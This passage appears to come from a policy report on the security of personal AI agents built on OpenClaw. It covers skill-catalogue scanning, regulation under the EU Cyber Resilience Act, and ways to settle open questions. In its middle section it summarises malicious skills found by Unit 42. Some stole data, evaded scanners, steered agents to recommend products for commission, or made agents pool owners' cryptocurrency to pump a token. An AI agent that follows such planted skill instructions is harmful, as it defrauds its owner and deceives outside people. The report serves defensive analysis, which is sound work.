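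4. ClawHub approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It scans every active skill again each day.

Mozilla's lists of malicious add-ons give Firefox users similar protection. OpenClaw concedes that the scans are "not a silver bullet", because a skill can give an agent harmful instructions in plain language without containing any known malware.

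Between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the checks and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two stole data from Macs and a third evaded the scanners. The other two used people's agents to make money for the publishers. One posed as a financial adviser and earned commissions by recommending products from a list on the publisher's website. The publisher could change that list at any time, and a scan of the skill's files would not show the change. OpenClaw deleted all five, and in June NVIDIA joined the screening.

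Those five are only the ones Unit 42 found, so comparing them with Koi's 12% can't show how much the checks helped. The checks also have gaps. ClawHub may allow an installation with only a warning while a scan is pending or out of date, and a skill that Hermes writes for itself never goes through a catalogue.

### Letting gatekeepers insist on safety

Employers, model companies, messaging platforms and governments can require safety from people who would not choose it themselves. The best support for this approach comes from cases where one company chose for everyone, such as Google with SELinux and Attentive with its container images.

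This strategy is most justified where the harm falls on people other than the agent's owner. One of the two money-making skills that Unit 42 found had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency and push up the price of a new token. The operator could then sell to outside buyers, who would bear the loss. Agents also write to other people in their owners' names, so a hijacked agent can deceive everyone in its owner's address book. Strategies that rely on users choosing safety will probably work worst here, because owners gain nothing by preventing such harm.

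Employers can limit what their staff run, as OpenAI does. It runs persistent agents like OpenClaw with sandboxing, automatic review and separate identities for agents. For its coding agent, it manages the settings centrally, lets routine actions through and stops riskier ones for review. A company without the staff to do this may simply ban agents. Bans are hard to enforce, because an employee can run OpenClaw on a private laptop and connect it to a work mailbox. Seri, of Zafran Security, told Fortune that there was little chance of squashing users' curiosity. By November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) was treating OpenClaw as a matter for the people who control administrator-level rights.

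Most agents need a model and a messaging account, so model companies and messaging platforms could refuse to serve unsafe agents. But neither can easily tell from its own servers whether an agent's sandbox is on. They could require attestation, as banks do through Play Integrity, but they would probably repeat the banks' mistake of checking whether software is approved rather than whether it is safe. Owners who run a model at home would not be subject to the model companies' rules.

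The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software on the EU market, already covers some of this software. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, and the remaining rules follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Those rules include a duty to ship products with secure default settings, so a company that sells a product built on OpenClaw may have to turn the sandbox on by default.

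The foundation behind OpenClaw will probably escape that duty, because the Act has lighter rules for "open-source stewards", organisations that support free software without selling it. According to OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, stewards must have a security strategy, report vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities, but don't have all of a manufacturer's obligations. TechTarget reports that the September reporting duty also applies to them. Stewards face no fines under the Act.

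Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the OpenClaw Foundation appears to be a steward, because it is funded by donations and sells nothing. A company that sold a hardened agent would probably be a manufacturer, which has heavier duties. The law could therefore raise the cost of providing a safer agent while placing lighter duties on the foundation behind the most popular one. The European Commission issued guidance on open-source software in July, but Thomas Murray, a consultancy, points out that it is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on what the Act means.

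### What would settle the disagreements

| Question in dispute | The opposing views | Observation that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is safety mostly a one-time cost? | Cohen thinks so; browser forks suggest that upkeep dominates | Whether NanoClaw's developers still deliver fixes quickly at the end of 2027, without another rewrite |
| Would users accept a sandbox? | Critics want it on; OpenClaw's maintainers fear complaints | An OpenClaw release with the sandbox on by default, and the share of users who turn it off |
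| Does containment prevent most harm? | Docker and NVIDIA stress isolation; Cohen adds approvals | A year of confirmed attacks, sorted by whether the agent went beyond the access its owner had granted |
| Do scans catch most malicious skills? | OpenClaw relies on them; Unit 42 found some that got through | Experts reading a random sample of skills by hand |
| Do gatekeepers reward safety or size? | Supporters expect safer agents; attestation on Android favoured approved ones | Whether large employers approve small, well-isolated agents or only the best-known |

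The random sample would be the easiest of these to arrange. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen skills and found no malicious ones, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all skills were malicious.

The sandbox test would be the most informative, but OpenClaw's maintainers could not measure the result from their own records, because by default an installation sends the foundation only a version check. They would have to ask volunteers to share their settings. They could also track npm downloads of the older versions to see who had refused to update.

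In the earlier example, a strict sandbox that only 5% of users turned on prevented 4% of all harm. If it were on by default and nine in ten users turned it off, it would still prevent 8%. The default would double the protection even if the maintainers were right about the complaints, provided the users who objected did not switch to something less safe.
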